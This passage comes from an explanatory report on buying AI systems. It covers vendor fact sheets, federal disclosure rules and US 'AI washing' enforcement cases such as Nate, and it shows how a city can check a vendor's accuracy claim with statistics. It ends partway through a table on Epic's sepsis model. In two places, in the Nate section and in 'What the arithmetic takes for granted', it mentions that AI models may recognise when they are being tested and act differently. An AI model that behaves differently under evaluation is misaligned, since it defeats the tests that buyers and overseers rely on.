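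The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of hundreds of US local governments, therefore wrote the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with questions for vendors about a product's training data, test data, current performance, biases, the conditions in which it does badly, and any study of its accuracy that an agency could review. Vendors who joined the coalition's registry pledged to complete a FactSheet for each AI system they meant to sell to governments. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets, so a city can read them before it contacts a vendor.

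### What 39 completed sheets contained

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere studied how well the form works and published their findings in a 2026 paper, which a co-author summarises in techbetter's *New research*. They collected 39 completed forms, each with answers to 23 questions. Two of the researchers independently scored the answers in four areas, then settled their disagreements. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial information, and 3 meant specific information. The team also interviewed 19 people who worked for vendors or public agencies.

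Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1, 10 scored 2 and only seven scored 3. On performance, 21 of the 39 reported no results (another passage of the paper gives 22 as the number with the lowest score). Eighteen of these 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. No vendor scored 3 on performance, a score that required results, a method, and details of who ran the tests and when the vendor would repeat them.

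These answers from the sheets show what the scores mean in practice:

| What the vendor disclosed | Score | What a buyer would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| An office chatbot shows "high accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback | Performance: 1 | What is the figure? |
| An office chatbot gives correct and relevant answers 79.5% of the time, against a target of 90% | Performance: 2 | On which questions, and who judged the answers? |
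| A system that detects objects in cities learned from data collected with "proprietary methods" | Training data: 1 | Data from which cities? |
| A permit-review tool learned from past project files that municipal permit offices had shared | Training data: 2 | Which municipalities, and under which building codes? |

The vendor that reported 79.5% gave buyers more information than the one that claimed "high accuracy", but it may well look worse to someone skimming both sheets. Grossman and Milgrom's argument holds only if buyers instead assume that a vendor with a good figure would have stated it.

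The few published figures were also hard to check. Vendors described their test data as "internal" or "proprietary", and none used a publicly available data set. A bad vendor can claim 90% accuracy on private data as easily as a good one, so a good vendor gains little by making the claim. Some vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. The form allows this because it lets vendors choose the measure. A permit office that wants to know how many defective applications an assistant clears has to ask for that specific number.

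### Why vendors leave gaps

The interviews suggest that vendors often leave gaps for reasons other than having something to hide. Public records laws can force a US government agency to release what a vendor sends it, and one vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Vendors regarded their prompts and methods as their advantage over competitors, and small firms without legal departments worried most. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. Some treated the sheet mainly as an advertisement that might be a customer's introduction to the product.

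These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A vendor that builds on someone else's model can't describe that model's training data. But it can test its own product, and publishing a result, for example that the assistant cleared 3% of defective applications, reveals little about how the product works. The need to protect methods is therefore a weak excuse for leaving performance results out of 21 sheets. Vendors may have had no good results to report, or no results at all. The study doesn't establish which, because the researchers judged what a reader could learn from the sheets and did not try to infer the vendors' intentions.

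Widespread nondisclosure also makes it easier for other vendors to withhold results. If more than half of vendors leave out their results, a city that rejected them all would lose most of its options. It is more likely to accept missing results as normal, and a vendor with poor results then loses nothing by withholding them.

The sample probably makes vendors in general look more open than they are, since companies that fill in a voluntary form are likely to be more willing to disclose than most. But the scoring scale was not designed for this form, and a low score may partly reflect that many of the answers were going to be public.

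### Fact sheets as the start of a conversation

The researchers recommend that cities use the sheets to start conversations with vendors and stop using them to judge quality. Even vague answers can prompt useful questions. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a city could ask who reviews what, and how often they overrule the system. An agency employee recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew that nobody was trying to catch it out. The researchers also want audits, pilots and system tests alongside the sheets, and they advise the coalition not to base any quality certificate on the sheets alone.

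This is sensible advice for a first meeting, since a vendor may tell a city in private what it would not publish. The evidence that conversations lead to better purchases is weaker. It consists of participants' accounts of their own experience, and the researchers worked in partnership with the coalition and recruited participants largely from its active members. Nobody compared the systems that cities bought after long conversations with those they bought without them. A good relationship can also raise a city's trust in a vendor without improving the city's knowledge of the product.

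### The US government's disclosure rules

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set disclosure rules for companies that want to sell large language models to the federal government. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements a presidential order of July 2025 and its two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The memo is due to lapse in December 2027.

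At a minimum, vendors must state which uses are inappropriate, supply "model, system, and/or data cards", and give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) also lists bias evaluation results, benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty, instructions the vendor added to steer the model's answers, and any changes it made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor that didn't develop the model must describe the controls it has added.

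Hickok objects mainly that vendors are allowed to evaluate themselves. She says vendors can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks even though it fails in ordinary use, and that AI companies often wrote the benchmarks themselves. An OMB memo of April 2025 requires independent evaluation of AI purchases, but the December memo doesn't mention it for language models. The April requirement may still apply, because the December memo supplements the earlier one. Hickok also criticises the December memo for setting no minimum level of detail for the cards, for sending users' complaints to the vendor, and for requiring agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". One existing contract is xAI's, which dates from September 2025 and runs for 18 months.

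Hickok's organisation had pressed OMB to require independent evaluation of vendors' claims, so she is not a neutral observer. But the FactSheet study supports her on the level of detail. The coalition's form has a direct question about current performance, and more than half of the vendors gave no figure. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reported on an earlier inventory in which federal agencies listed 227 systems likely to affect civil rights or physical safety. The agencies had no documentation of the training and evaluation data for at least 25 of these systems, and no access to the source code for at least 105.

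The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states also make disclosure compulsory, by awarding and renewing AI contracts only if the vendor supplies a fact sheet. This would help where vendors stay silent for fear of competitors, because every bidder would have to reveal the same things. It would do much less about claims that nobody can check, since a vendor could meet the requirement with another 90% figure from internal testing. The FactSheet researchers likewise warn policymakers about the shortcomings of vendors' self-disclosure, whether voluntary or mandatory.

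### What buyers do with the information

Buyers also complain about vendors' claims. *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 450 senior technology decision-makers in the UK, the US, France and Germany. Of these, 78% said many AI companies make claims that are difficult to verify or compare, and 61% were unsure which products were credible. The Hoffman Agency, which ran the survey, sells communications services to technology companies, so it benefits if vendors conclude that their messages aren't working. The answers are opinions about the market, and the agency did not check any vendor's claims.

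When claims are hard to verify, 37% of respondents favour larger or more established suppliers and 16% abandon the purchase. The preference for established suppliers fits Akerlof's point about brand names. But there has been no collapse in AI buying of the kind the lemons model predicts in the extreme case, and more than a third of respondents planned to spend more on generative AI over the next year.

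The buyers surveyed most often said that a transparent explanation of how the product works raises their confidence (46%), followed by customer case studies with measurable outcomes (41%). Independent validation came in at 36%, behind technical benchmarks. Vendors can write explanations and choose case studies themselves, so these buyers seem to reward evidence that the vendor controls at least as much as evidence it doesn't, which weakens the pressure on vendors to have their claims checked.

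Many buyers may not notice what is missing from vendors' disclosures. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports on a half-day workshop that techUK, a British technology trade association, held with vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. Participants said that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them. They also said that buyers lacked the bargaining power or technical knowledge to demand better disclosures. A workshop can't show how common these problems are, though vendors took part and the conclusion doesn't flatter them. Participants added that suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that customers already use, sometimes without telling them. In such cases the customer receives no disclosure and makes no new purchase during which to ask for one.

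### Making silence expensive

A buyer can recreate some of the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom assumed. In its invitation to bid, the city can specify the figure it wants, such as the share of defective applications cleared, and say that it will treat a missing answer as a failure. It can offer to keep sensitive answers confidential as far as the law allows, which removes one legitimate reason not to answer. It can accept "we don't know" about the training data of another company's model, but not about the vendor's own test results. Agencies often use certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO as a rough guide to a vendor's general practices, but the city can ask instead for evidence about the product itself.

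Grossman's paper also covered warranties, which can work when a buyer can't check quality in advance but can recognise failure later. The city could demand a partial refund if officials find that the assistant clears more than 2% of defective applications. A vendor confident of staying below 2% risks little by agreeing, while one that expects 5% would have to raise its price or refuse. Vendors can fairly object that performance depends on the customer's data and on how its staff use the product, as several did about their FactSheet answers. A city that scans its plans badly, for example, would cause some of the errors itself. The two sides could agree in advance on a set of files and on who judges the results, but the warranty would then depend on how well the city runs the trial.

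## False and unsupported claims by vendors

Unlike an unanswered question, a false answer from a vendor gives the buyer no warning. Exaggerated or false claims that a product uses AI, or about what its AI can do, are usually called *AI washing*, after "greenwashing", the practice of overstating a company's environmental record. US regulators have documented most of the known cases. Several involve investors who bought shares rather than organisations that bought software, but the investors relied on the same sort of claims that a vendor would make to a city.

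### Four kinds of misleading claim

A vendor can claim a capability its product doesn't have, conceal that people do the work of a supposedly automated product, quote an accuracy figure without evidence, or leave out limits it knows about. The table gives one case of each.

| How the claim misleads | Company and claim | What US authorities say | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented capability | Delphia: its AI uses clients' data to pick investments | It had no such AI | Settled, no admission |
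| Hidden human labour | Nate: its app succeeds 93–97% of the time without a human | People placed nearly every order | Charges pending, founder pleaded not guilty |
| Accuracy figure without support | Workado: its detector of AI-written text is 98% accurate | 53% on general text | Settled, no admission |
| Known limits left out | Presto Automation: its voice AI removes the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders still needed human help | Settled, no admission |

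When a company settles with a US agency, it usually neither admits nor denies the agency's findings, and no court tests them. Such findings deserve more weight than an accusation, because the agency has investigated and the company chose not to fight, but less than a verdict, because companies also settle to save legal costs.

Delphia, an investment adviser, claimed to predict which companies were "about to make it big". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, Delphia said that its AI learned from clients' own data, but it had never built an algorithm that used those data. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but continued to advertise the feature. Global Predictions, another adviser, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found both firms' statements false and misleading.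 Delphia settled for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000 in March 2024, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

Kubient went further and made up test results for KAI, its software meant to detect fake views of online advertisements. When Kubient offered its shares to the public, it claimed that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleges that the company had analysed no real data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case over the company's accounts and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

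Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing found the tool right 53% of the time on general text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado had trained the model only on academic writing but sold the tool for ordinary marketing copy as well. Its settlement with the FTC involved no payment, but the company must have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

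Presto sold voice ordering to fast-food chains. In January 2025 the SEC found that the company had not told investors that another firm owned and ran the speech recognition in an early version of the product. Presto also did not disclose how often people had to step in. Both facts matter to a restaurant chain because they affect who handles its customers' voices and how much labour the product saves.

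### The Nate case

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to sell an app that would let people buy from any online shop with one tap. A shopper would press "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, and AI would select the size, enter the address and payment details, and place the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him the same day. They accuse him of telling investors that AI did this work when people did it. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

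The SEC's complaint (2025) sets out what Saniger told investors and what the SEC believes was happening at the time. The last row of the table comes from Quinn Emanuel's account of the case.

| When | What Saniger said, as alleged | What was happening, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| First funding round, 2019 to April 2020 | The app could buy things "without human intervention", in 10 seconds on average | Contractors, mostly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand |
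| February 2020 | It succeeded 93–97% of the time, and over 99% on the sites its customers used most | People completed virtually all orders |
| Second funding round, February to June 2021 | Its "neural networks" used websites as shoppers do | An employee told him in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero" |
| After June 2022 | People completed purchases only in certain "edge cases" | Contractors and simple bots did the work |

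Saniger gave the February 2020 figures after an employee of a venture capital fund asked him how often the app failed "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He said they covered "the automation piece only" and assumed users who represented the whole world. The SEC argues that his answer still implied that most purchases needed no human. The employee had also tried the app with a real purchase, which went through. The fund invested $4 million in April 2020 and another $5.4 million a year later.

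The fund did more than many buyers do by asking for a specific number and running a test. Neither step helped, because Nate supplied the number and controlled how the order was processed. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete test purchases by hand, and gave them the email addresses of a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

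CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI* reports a similar allegation from the indictment. After a deadly tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog. Saniger directed staff to put investors' transactions first, to avoid suspicion. The fund would have done better to order under names that Nate didn't know. Even then, a single order would probably have gone through, since contractors served ordinary customers too. A thousand orders in the same minute would have revealed more. (Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them, which raises a similar problem.)

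Most of Nate's staff could not have revealed its automation rate. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and explained that the data were a "trade secret". A salesperson who assured a customer that the AI worked might therefore have been sincere. Even honest assurances from a vendor's staff give a buyer only weak evidence about things the staff have no access to.

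Prosecutors say that Saniger bought AI technology for Nate from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it never completed purchases consistently. In autumn 2021 Nate built bots, simpler programs that worked only on websites they had been prepared for. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch to investors, saying they crashed whenever a shop added a product. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites earlier reporting that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021, while prosecutors put automation at effectively zero. The bots may explain the difference if the 60% figure dates from the end of the year, when they were running.

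Nate raised about $42 million. In June 2022 the technology news site *The Information* published an article that cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Investors lost nearly everything, although the SEC says Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares to one of them in June 2021.

*SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the SEC had not yet managed to serve its complaint on Saniger in Spain. *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (MLex, 2025) reported in December that he had waived extradition and pleaded not guilty in the criminal case. He is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. By June 2026 the SEC had served its complaint, and the criminal court had set a September deadline for motions and a status conference for 5 November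 2026. Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case over claims about AI to proceed towards trial instead of settling.

### What people dispute about Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company, sold custom apps and said an AI called Natasha helped assemble them. It became insolvent in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Soon afterwards, a story spread online that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

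Former Builder.ai engineers disputed this in interviews with *The Pragmatic Engineer*, a software newsletter. They described a working system that generated code with commercial language models. The company also employed many outside developers to build customers' apps and, by their account, did so openly. The story probably spread so easily because it resembled a better-sourced one from 2019, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated its AI and relied mostly on human engineers.

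The more serious questions about Builder.ai's collapse concern its finances. Bloomberg reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. It also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts, a practice that can inflate sales. VerSe denied any wrongdoing, and none of this comes from a court judgment. The evidence that Builder.ai exaggerated and badly overstated its sales is much stronger than the evidence that 700 people posed as its AI.

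Using people isn't deceptive if the vendor discloses it. A city might even prefer a permit assistant with human reviewers. But it would need to know about them, because they can see residents' floor plans, and because adding staff costs more than adding computers when applications double in spring.

### What regulators have to prove

The legal tests differ mostly in what they require about the company's state of mind.

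| Rule | Who can use it | What they must prove about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | FTC | Nothing |
| Securities Act, section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC | Negligence |
| Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | SEC and investors | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Criminal securities and wire fraud | Federal prosecutors | Deliberate fraud, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Breach of an express warranty | The buyer | Nothing |
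| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The buyer | Knowledge or recklessness |

The FTC set out its test of deception in a policy statement in 1983. It has three parts:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers.
- Those customers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or even that anyone was misled, so its test is broader than the definitions of deception by intent and by function. A vendor that believes an inflated figure from a faulty test deceives nobody under either definition, but the FTC could still act against the claim. The test generally does not cover empty praise such as "outstanding", because reasonable customers don't rely on it.

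The FTC also requires companies to have evidence before they make a claim. It reasons that an objective claim, such as "95% accurate", implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. A vendor that guesses 95% has therefore misled its customers about what it knew, even if a later test shows that the guess was correct. How much evidence is enough depends on the kind of claim, the harm a false one would do, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says "tests show" something must have those tests.

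DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", settled an FTC complaint for $193,000. The complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The rule that vendors must have evidence for their claims is probably more useful to buyers than the ban on false statements, since a buyer can seldom prove that a figure is wrong but can easily ask to see the test that produced it.

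Securities law takes account of state of mind, and the SEC's case against Saniger relies on two levels of it. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC accuses him of misleading investors knowingly or recklessly. Under parts of section 17(a), it needs to prove only negligence, meaning that a reasonably careful person would have avoided the misstatement. The SEC could therefore lose on the more serious charge and win on the other. The employee's message about a rate of "essentially zero" and the engineers' regular updates matter mainly for proving knowledge, because the app's failure to work is enough to show that the claims were false.

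The choice between these charges greatly affects the outcome. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts Nate with a case on similar facts, apparently Presto, that the SEC had settled a few months earlier as negligent fraud without a financial penalty. Saniger, by contrast, faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two criminal counts. The law firm sees this as a sign that prosecutors are growing more confident in AI cases. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing-Related Securities Fraud* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the case "a garden-variety fraud" that prosecutors would have pursued anyway. Older cases support that view. According to the SEC, the blood-testing company Theranos ran most of its samples on modified versions of commercially available machines, and the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype rolling down a slope as if it were driving. *The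 D&O Diary* also points out that Nate was a private company, since people often assume that securities law covers only listed companies.

### Claims made to businesses

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies that used AI to deceive people or sold AI tools for doing so. One was against DoNotPay, and three others involved schemes that promised customers an income from online shops. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), an article from the law firm Holland & Knight republished by Mondaq, reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen cases related to AI washing in 2025. Many of its most recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, which are subject to the same standards for evidence and deception as claims made to consumers.

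The outcome may still differ, because the FTC asks what a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand. A city with an IT department might be expected to know that a figure from a vendor's internal test is weak evidence about its own files, while a small shop owner might not. Some of the FTC's cases involving business customers concern buyers more like the shop owner. In August 2025, for example, it sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a conversational program that would supposedly replace their sales staff.

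The FTC has also pursued companies further up the supply chain. Under a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", a company can be liable for giving another the tools to deceive, such as brochures, sales scripts or prepared answers to customers' questions. If a developer gave the permit vendor a leaflet with an invented accuracy figure, and the vendor passed it on to the city, the FTC could act against both. This would matter for AI products because the firm that speaks to the customer often doesn't know how the underlying model performs.

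The doctrine has limits, and political support for it varies. As part of Operation AI Comply, the FTC used it to obtain an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce false customer reviews, but withdrew the order in December 2025. Supplying a false sales leaflet, which has no honest use, is easier to condemn than supplying a general tool like Rytr's that some customers could misuse.

Observers disagree about how actively the SEC still pursues false claims about AI. Fleischaker describes them as a priority for the agency's technology unit. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law's report that the SEC has stepped back from such cases under its current chairman. Law firms that defend companies against regulators have a reason to stress the risk of enforcement, so the report of a retreat deserves some weight. Meanwhile, investors have filed more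 suits. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. These suits cover more than AI washing, and any money they recover goes to shareholders, not to customers who bought a useless product.

### What a business buyer can recover

Buyers have no right to sue under the FTC Act, so a city usually has to rely on its contract and the general law of misrepresentation. These rules vary between US states and between countries.

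The simplest legal claim is for breach of warranty. In US sales law, a vendor's factual statement that forms part of the basis of the bargain is an express warranty, even if the vendor never uses the word "warranty" and believes the statement. Courts have often applied these rules to software, though it is less clear whether they cover software the vendor runs on its own servers. The buyer can usually recover the difference between the product's value as promised and its value as delivered. Suppose the permit assistant would have saved the city $300,000 a year at 95% accuracy and saves only $120,000 at 88%. The city could claim $180,000 for each year.

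The contract often removes much of this protection. Vendors commonly include a clause stating that the written agreement replaces everything said before it, which can exclude the 95% claimed in the brochure. Other clauses disclaim warranties, cap compensation at a year's fees, or rule out indirect losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit after the assistant approves a building without a fire exit. The cheapest protection for a city is to copy the vendor's important claims into the contract.

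Misrepresentation covers statements that led the buyer to sign. A buyer who proves fraud can usually cancel the contract and recover its money, or keep the contract and claim damages. To prove fraud, the buyer must show that the vendor knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and that the buyer reasonably relied on it. English law favours buyers more in one respect, because under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 a vendor that made a false statement is liable unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The vendor must therefore produce its evidence, much as the FTC requires.

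The best-known English example predates modern AI. In 2000 the broadcaster BSkyB hired the IT company EDS to build a customer service system. EDS had falsely claimed that it had properly analysed how long the work would take, and in 2010 a judge found this fraudulent. The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but the cap did not apply to fraud, and the parties settled for £318 million. Few buyers could afford to litigate on that scale, and it would not be worthwhile for a city with a $200,000 assistant.

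Public buyers in the US may also be able to use false claims acts. The federal government and many states have these laws, which let them recover up to three times their losses from contractors who knowingly bill them on false grounds. Whether a city can use such a law depends on the state.

### Why enforcement comes after the purchase

Prosecutors charged Saniger nearly six years after his first alleged false statements to investors, and more than two years after Nate closed. Customers were unlikely to notice the problem, because people who receive their parcels have no reason to ask who placed the order. In Nate's case, a news article drew attention to it. Customers of an insolvent vendor can still file claims for their losses, but lenders with rights over the company's assets are usually paid first.

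Regulators also face deadlines. The SEC generally has five years to seek civil penalties. The first investment it describes in detail arrived on 27 March 2020, and Saniger agreed in February 2025 to suspend the time limit for two weeks. The period for that investment would therefore have ended on 10 April 2025, and the SEC sued on 9 April.

Even a quick and successful case may do little for existing customers. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law the FTC had long used to obtain refunds directly through the courts did not allow this. The FTC can still recover money in other ways, for instance if a seller breaks a specific FTC rule, but its orders often only forbid the company to repeat the claim. In 2024, however, it settled with Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, over claims about what the scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but it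 did not make up for the time they had already spent relying on the scanners.

A buyer's deadline for suing may be shorter than the regulator's. In most US states, a claim for breach of warranty on goods expires four years after delivery, even if the buyer hasn't discovered the problem by then, and a contract can shorten this to one year. A company that bought a fake AI product in 2019 could have lost its claim in 2023, before any regulator had acted. The main exception is a warranty that explicitly covers future performance. In that case, the period starts when the buyer discovers the failure or should have discovered it. The city should therefore ask the vendor to promise that the assistant will stay within the agreed error limits throughout the contract, not just on the day of delivery.

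## Testing a performance claim on the buyer's own cases

Testing an accuracy figure before signing may take a few weeks, while suing over a false one takes years. The city is well placed to run such a test because it keeps thousands of past applications and knows how its officials decided them. Many fact sheets give no performance figure, but the permit vendor claimed 95% accuracy, and the city can check that by running past applications through the assistant and counting how often the results match the officials' decisions.

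### A trial with 200 past applications

The city numbers last year's 10,000 applications and lets a random number generator pick 200. If staff chose the files, they would probably remember the odd cases, and the vendor would prefer the tidy ones. Two officials judge each file again without seeing the assistant's answer. The vendor receives the files without the outcomes, and ideally mixed in with ordinary work so that it can't tell which ones belong to the trial. (Nate allegedly had staff complete investors' test purchases by hand.)

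Suppose the assistant classifies 182 of the 200 correctly, or 91%. Another 200 files would have given a slightly different result, so the city needs to know which true accuracies could plausibly have produced 182. If the assistant's accuracy across all such files is *a*, the chance of exactly *k* correct answers is C(200, *k*) × *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* files from 200. The "exact" method, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, uses this formula twice:

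- The lower limit is the accuracy at which 182 or more correct answers would have a chance of only 2.5%. This is 86.1%.
- The upper limit is the accuracy at which 182 or fewer would have a chance of only 2.5%. This is 94.6%.

The vendor's 95% lies just outside this interval. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would do this badly in only about 1.2% of trials. (Statisticians call the range a 95% confidence interval because at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. It's a coincidence that the vendor claims the same number.)

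The result was close, since 95% would have been inside the interval if the assistant had got 184 files right. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many files. A trial of 200 files can therefore expose a large exaggeration, but it can't distinguish 95% accuracy from 93%.

The city should also decide in advance to run the trial only once. An assistant that is right 91% of the time has a 2.5% chance of scoring 95% or better on 200 files. If its vendor can run the trial ten times, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one score reaches 95% rises to 22%. A vendor that tests its own product often and publishes the best result can get an inflated figure in the same way.

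### What a program that approves everything would score

If 95% of the city's applications were sound, instead of the 90% in the earlier example, the sample would contain 190 sound and 10 defective ones. A program that cleared every application would then score 95%. This is the figure the vendor advertises and four percentage points more than the real assistant scored.

The city therefore has to separate the assistant's 18 mistakes by type. Suppose it needlessly sent 14 sound applications to an official and cleared 4 defective ones. It then made mistakes on 7% of the sound files, which is within the city's 10% limit, and on 40% of the defective files, where the limit is 2%. But 10 defective files is a tiny sample, and the exact interval for the 40% figure runs from 12% to 74%. The trial measured overall accuracy fairly well, but it gave only a rough estimate of how often the assistant clears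 defective applications, though even the low end is far above the limit.

A better design draws two samples, for example 200 files that turned out to be sound and 200 that turned out to be defective, so that each type of mistake gets its own interval. If the city wants an overall figure, it can weight the two results by their real proportions. With the numbers above, that is 95% × 93% + 5% × 60%, or about 91%. But the defective sample contains only defects that past officials noticed, so it can't show how the assistant handles the defects they tend to miss.

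### How many clean files support a claim about rare failures

Some mistakes are so serious that the city would like to see none at all, such as clearing a building without a fire exit. Suppose the assistant makes no such mistake in *n* independent cases. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

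(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the system handles 300 cases without a failure, the city can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is three years of the city's applications. Checking them would take 30,000 hours if two officials each spent half an hour on every file. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n* for *n* cases, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

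A vendor that promises no more than one dangerous mistake in 10,000 cases should therefore be able to say where its 30,000 checked cases came from. A single city can't confirm such a figure by trial, so it would do better to have an official check the fire exits on every plan, whatever the assistant concludes.

The *n* in the rule counts only cases in which the failure could have happened. A random sample of 300 files contains about 15 defective ones, so even if the assistant handles all 300 correctly, the city can rule out only miss rates above roughly 18%. To support its 2% limit, the city needs to test about 150 defective files and find that the assistant clears none of them. It can get that many by drawing about 3,000 files at random or by taking 150 already known to be defective.

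### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These calculations assume that the trial cases are a random draw from the cases the assistant will meet in use. Last year's archive comes close, but the building code may have changed since then, and the archive may lack hopeless applications that counter staff sent back before anyone registered them. An archived file can also contain an official's note or a letter to the architect that reveals the decision. The city has to remove these, since a new application won't have them.

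The cases also need to be independent. If a developer filed 60 applications for the same standard house, an assistant that gets one right will probably get all 60 right, so the 60 applications count for little more than one case.

The system must also behave in use as it did in the trial. This fails if the vendor later supplies a different model, or if the model can detect that it is being tested. It can also fail without any change to the software, because architects may learn which phrases get a plan approved, and officials who used to read everything may start to skim.

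### An accuracy figure that failed at other hospitals

A vendor can measure a model's performance honestly and still give buyers a figure that is wrong for their own cases. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US market for inpatient records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported the model's quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without sepsis. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. In Epic's tests at three sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

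Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

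Epic had not necessarily made a mistake. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which he said came from billing codes. The researchers used clinical criteria. Similarly, the permit vendor could count a classification as correct if the city never reversed it, while the officials ask whether the plan met the code.

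*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026) combined the Michigan result with results from ten other sites and found an average of 0.65. The first version of the sepsis model scored from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in one network, so none of these hospitals could have used an average to predict its own score. Epic's figures were also too high for its models of readmission and end-of-life care. However, its model of patient deterioration averaged 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. The true averages may be lower, since Patel and colleagues suspect that hospitals are less likely to publish poor results.

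Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The table gives their results. The last two rows assume that each hospital sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

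| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
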